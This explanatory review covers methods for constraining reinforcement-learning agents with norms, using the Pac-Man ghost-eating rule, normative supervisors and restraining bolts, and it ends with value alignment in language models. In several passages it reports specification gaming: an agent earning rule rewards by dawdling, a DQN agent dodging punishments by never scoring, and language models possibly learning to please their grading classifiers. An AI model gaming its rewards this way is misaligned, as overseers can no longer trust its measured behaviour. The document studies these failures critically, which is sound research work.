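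They start from the fact that an act can be good for the person who does it but morally wrong, so each standard needs its own measure. In reinforcement learning, the natural measure is a reward function. An action is right by a given standard if it belongs to the policy that maximizes that standard's reward. The game's reward can measure Pac-Man's self-interest, but judging Pac-Man morally would require a second reward function that contains only moral considerations. The reward behind π_C mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with the goals of the game, so in their view it represents neither morality nor self-interest.

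The learned weights support this description. Only the weight on ghosts relates to the rule. The other three, on dots, winning and losing, make up about 23% of the total absolute weight. Pac-Man keeps the rule whenever it eats no ghosts, but under these weights such a game still scores worse if it dies than if it wins. Knoks and Slavkovik accidentally overstate the mixture by misprinting the weight on winning as 0.5507, ten times its real value, which would raise these three weights' share to 45%.

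Their conclusion is stronger than this evidence allows. The experiment does have a separate standard outside the agent, since the researchers counted how many ghosts the agent ate. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that in research on systems that follow explicit norms, it is natural to call behavior moral when it complies with norms that people have stipulated to be moral. One could stipulate "do not eat ghosts" in the same way and judge every game by that norm, which would be arbitrary but clear.

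Noothigattu and colleagues also claim less in the body of their paper than the later title suggests. They mostly write about "constraints", which could come from laws, business guidelines or social norms as well as from ethics, and they chose the rule about ghosts only for demonstration. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that Noothigattu's team never calls π_C a moral policy, though they think the paper implies that it is one. Their objection is therefore a good one against the words "ethical values", but it is weaker against the experiment.

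The mixture also creates a practical problem. Because the constraint side also rewards dots and winning, setting λ = 1 makes the agent play like the demonstrator rather than follow only the rule. A cleaner method would keep the game's known reward fixed and learn only what the demonstrator had added to it. The agent would then have the separate function that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, and λ could set the weight of the rule alone.

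Nobody can recover that function from the published weights. The demonstrator's actual value for a ghost was −800, but scaling the weights so that a dot is worth its true 10 points gives about −3,400, and scaling them to match the reward for winning gives about −8,800.

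## Later work: written rules and richer demonstrations

The Pac-Man rule that Noothigattu and colleagues hid from their agent later became a test for methods in which people write the rule down. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues called this version of the game "vegan" and added a "vegetarian" one, in which only the blue ghost is off limits. They kept the 2019 maze and its maximum scores, so readers can compare the two groups' results. Most later users of the test also work at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, so it is not yet a field-wide standard.

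### A supervisor that checks every move

Neufeld's team starts with an agent that has already learned to play for points. They add a normative supervisor, a program that holds a list of written norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions). At each step of the game:

1. The supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether the ghosts are scared, into logical statements.
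2. A theorem prover combines these statements with the norms and works out which moves they forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent's policy picks the best of the rest.
4. If no move is left, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it breaks. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score.

The ban on eating ghosts does not mention directions, so the researchers also had to define eating in terms of moves. If Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 4), going north counts as eating the ghost and is therefore banned. Because ghosts move at random, the definitions rule out any move that could bring Pac-Man and a scared ghost together. The logic is "defeasible", which means that an exception or a more important rule can override a rule.

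Neufeld and colleagues credit the 2019 method with smoothly combining good play and compliance, but they object that its ethical reasoning is still partly implicit. The method gives no justification for its choices, and they doubt that it would stay transparent with a more complex set of norms, such as one with exceptions and conflicts. They add that when an agent learns ethical values through training, even a small change in those values requires retraining it.

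The argument that the supervisor avoids retraining is strong. To let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts, the 2019 team would have needed new demonstrations, a feature that separates the two colors, a new constraint policy and a newly trained orchestrator. With the supervisor, they would only need to delete one rule. The supervisor's advantage in justifying decisions is more limited. It can identify the norm that ruled out a move and save a report whenever Pac-Man breaks a norm, but it cannot explain why the policy chose one permitted move over another.

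### Why Pac-Man still eats a few ghosts

Without the supervisor, a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.7 of them per game. With the supervisor, the same policy won 92 of 100 games and ate no ghosts, though it ate at least one in a longer test.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, built a second supervisor using answer set programming, in which a solver looks for the set of conclusions that breaks the rules at the lowest total cost. They tested it on 1,000 vegan games and compared it with the earlier supervisor:

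| | Earlier supervisor | Hatschka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Average score | 1,209.86 | 1,217 |
| Blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Average running time | 10.1 s | 6.7 s |

Over 1,000 games, this means 43 ghosts with the earlier supervisor and 31 with the newer one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size or a difference of five wins, but the time saved is more convincing.

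The vegetarian comparison is weaker, because the earlier supervisor's figures match those from its 2021 test, which had only 100 games. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their winning rate was lower (90.6% against 94%) because their Pac-Man puts not eating ghosts ahead of winning. With so few games for the earlier supervisor, the difference may be due to chance.

Pac-Man eats some ghosts because it has no safe move. Two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man in a corridor, where any move, including standing still, might result in eating one. In other cases, the supervisor cannot detect the problem in time. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a capsule together, the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move. Swallowing the capsule makes the ghost scared, and Pac-Man eats the ghost in the same step.

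The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from such traps unless someone adds a rule. Neufeld's team used the violation reports to find four risky places in the maze and banned Pac-Man from entering them when a ghost was near. In the next 100 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. But extra rules can also make Pac-Man play worse. When the team later banned it from the cells with capsules in the vegan game, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that its policy was trained without this ban and could keep recommending a forbidden step while Pac-Man stood still.

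These results do not show that written norms work better than the 2019 demonstrations. The agent of Hatschka and colleagues ate 0.031 ghosts per game, about the same as the 2019 constraint policy's 0.03. The training and the agents also differed. Without any constraint, the 2019 reward policy averaged 1,676 points, while the one in the first supervisor paper averaged 1,504.

Hatschka and colleagues also misreport the 2019 result. They write that the number of ghosts eaten fell to one when the constraint had enough weight, and call this similar to their own result. This does not match the original figure, whether they mean one ghost in total or one per game, which would be more than 30 times as many.

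### The cost of writing rules down

For a rule this simple, written norms and demonstrations seem to produce much the same behavior. But someone has to write the norms, and Hatschka and colleagues concede that even simple obligations can take "a substantial number of weak constraints" to encode. To ban eating ghosts, they had to go through the possible positions of a nearby ghost and forbid the risky moves in each case. Some duties would be much harder to encode. An agent that must make sure a child stays dry has to avoid splashing the child, and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

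In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) argue that written rules suit games like Pac-Man but become "prohibitively difficult" to hard-code as the number of norms grows, and that many social norms are unwritten. They also criticize learned norms because nobody can verify that an agent has learned all the important ones. Their method uses both. Written safety and legal rules limit which actions the agent can take, while norms learned from data affect its reward through a "reputation" between 0 and 1. An agent with a reputation of 0.2 receives 2 points for an action that normally earns 10.

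The agent's reputation falls when it breaks a norm and recovers as it behaves well. In a traffic simulation, an agent whose reputation could recover in 15 steps broke the learned norms more often than one that needed 45. Letting an agent break learned norms but not written rules is sensible where the written rules are more important. But this approach would not let a car exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital unless someone had written that exception.

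### Punishing violations during training

If a supervisor only filters moves, the agent's policy does not learn the norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) therefore used the supervisor during training to punish the agent for each forbidden move. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the agent learned the vegan behavior regardless of the size of the punishment.

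The Vienna group then adapted the "restraining bolt", a method named after a device for controlling droids in *Star Wars*. The original method gives an agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule. As Neufeld and Ciabattoni explain in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" also counts as satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so an agent can collect rewards by dawdling on an empty road. Their *normative restraining bolt* punishes violations instead.

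In the 2025 version, the *ordered normative restraining bolt*, designers rank the norms and an algorithm calculates how large each punishment must be. An agent that learns optimally will break the norms as little as possible, with higher-ranked norms taking priority. Designers can also switch individual norms off and on. The researchers tested the method in a grid world where reaching a market by a deadline ranked above staying out of dangerous areas. The agent crossed a dangerous area once because it had no other way out, but avoided a second crossing that would have earned it more.

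This calculation needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment, so it does not scale to Pac-Man. A strict ranking can also produce useless behavior. For example, if avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replaced the calculation with a search. For each set of norms, they trained neural networks with 100 different punishment settings and kept the setting that best balanced points against violations.

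They used two standard training methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each move, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The maze was smaller than in 2019, with 55 dots and a maximum score of 1,795. One new norm set a deadline, requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. It conflicted with the vegan norm and took priority over it. Another norm required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The results below are averages over 20 separately trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games.

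| Norms | Method | Vegan violations per game | Missed deadlines per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93.1% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89.2% |
| Vegan and deadline | DQN | 0.093 | 0.406 | 18.1% |
| Vegan and deadline | PPO | 1.032 | 0.036 | 81.7% |
| Vegan, deadline and standing still | DQN | 0.860 | 0.119 | 77.4% |
| Vegan, deadline and standing still | PPO | 1.099 | 0.033 | 90.0% |

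When the vegan norm and the deadline conflict, the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost, and PPO came close to this. DQN failed by hardly scoring. In at least half of its games, it avoided the punishments for eating a ghost and for missing the deadline, which is only possible if its score never reached 100.

The vegan results are better than the 2019 result of 0.03 ghosts eaten per game, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that ghosts are harder to avoid in the smaller maze. But their vegan agents trained for 2.5 to 5 million steps, while the 2019 orchestrator trained for 100 games.

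The researchers also trained DQN on images of the game. It broke the vegan norm in fewer than one in 1,000 games, but training failed when that norm conflicted with the deadline. The researchers still supplied correct information about when Pac-Man had broken a norm, so the network did not have to detect violations from the images.

Even with written norms, the designer still decides how much more a high-ranked norm counts than a lower one. In a test that combined the deadline with the vegetarian norm, raising this factor meant the agent missed slightly fewer deadlines but ate many more forbidden ghosts. As with λ, choosing the factor requires testing several values.

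### Learning only the penalty

Rossi and Mattei continued to work with demonstrations but, with Arie Glazier, Andrea Loreggia and others, changed what the agent learns from them. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) keeps the task's known reward fixed and looks only for the penalties that would explain why the demonstrator behaved differently from an agent that only maximizes that reward.

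Their tests use a grid of 81 cells. An ordinary step subtracts 4 points, reaching the goal adds 10, and certain cells, moves or colors carry a hidden penalty of 50. The algorithm assumes that people become exponentially more likely to take a route as its total reward rises, which lets it select one set of penalties among the many that would fit.

This addresses two weaknesses of the Pac-Man method. Knoks and Slavkovik had complained that the learned part included the goals of the game, which it no longer does, and the penalties are now on the same scale as the known reward. However, the designer must know that reward.

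Glazier and colleagues write that the Pac-Man method's constraints cannot be extracted or transferred to another setting. The first claim is overstated, since the published weights show a penalty for eating ghosts. Their new method makes transfer easier. In 50 trials, an agent that carried penalties over from one grid to another learned faster and earned more reward than one that started afresh.

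An earlier paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), also replaced the orchestrator, using a psychological model of how people choose. In this model, a student picking lunch thinks about taste at one moment and health at the next, and a preference builds up until the student chooses a dish. The agent likewise switches its attention between the reward policy's ratings of each move and the constraint policy's.

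This lets the psychological model favor a compromise. Suppose the reward policy gives three moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constraint policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In any weighted average of the two policies, the middle move stays at 1/3 and at least one other move is as likely or likelier. People often choose the middle move, and the psychological model can make it the most likely choice, while the 2019 orchestrator could never have picked it.

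On 100 random grids, the new agent took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than one that used weighted averages. The researchers did not compare it with the 2019 orchestrator. All the demonstrations came from an optimal computer policy, so the experiment does not show that the agent makes trade-offs as people do. It is also not obvious that an ethical agent should copy human biases, although the researchers suggest, among other uses, that a model of these biases could help a system warn people about their mistakes.

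### Several moral values in language models

Bouneffouf and Kush Varshney, who both worked on the Pac-Man paper, applied the idea of combining separately trained policies to language models. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of a model, each to follow one value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Another model receives all five answers to a question, along with a profile of how much the user cares about each value, and writes a single reply. The profile plays a similar role to λ, but it can change with every user without retraining.

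Training raised the share of answers that conformed to the chosen value, for example from 74.7% to 96.7% for care. The same classifiers supplied the training reward and measured the results, so the agents may partly have learned to score well on them without conforming better to the value.

The combined system scored highest on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with a human-written answer. This is weak evidence of moral alignment, because adding "not" can reverse a reply's judgment without changing its other words. The system had also trained on answers from the same collection, whereas the Llama models it was compared with only received examples in their prompts.

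In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) split the answers of five such agents into single moral claims and score pairs of claims on each value. They merge the five sets of scores in 104 ways, keep five of the results that differ most from the others, and repeat the process. On one question they report in detail, the best single agent in the first round scored 0.858 for similarity to the human answer, and the best combination in any round scored 0.866.
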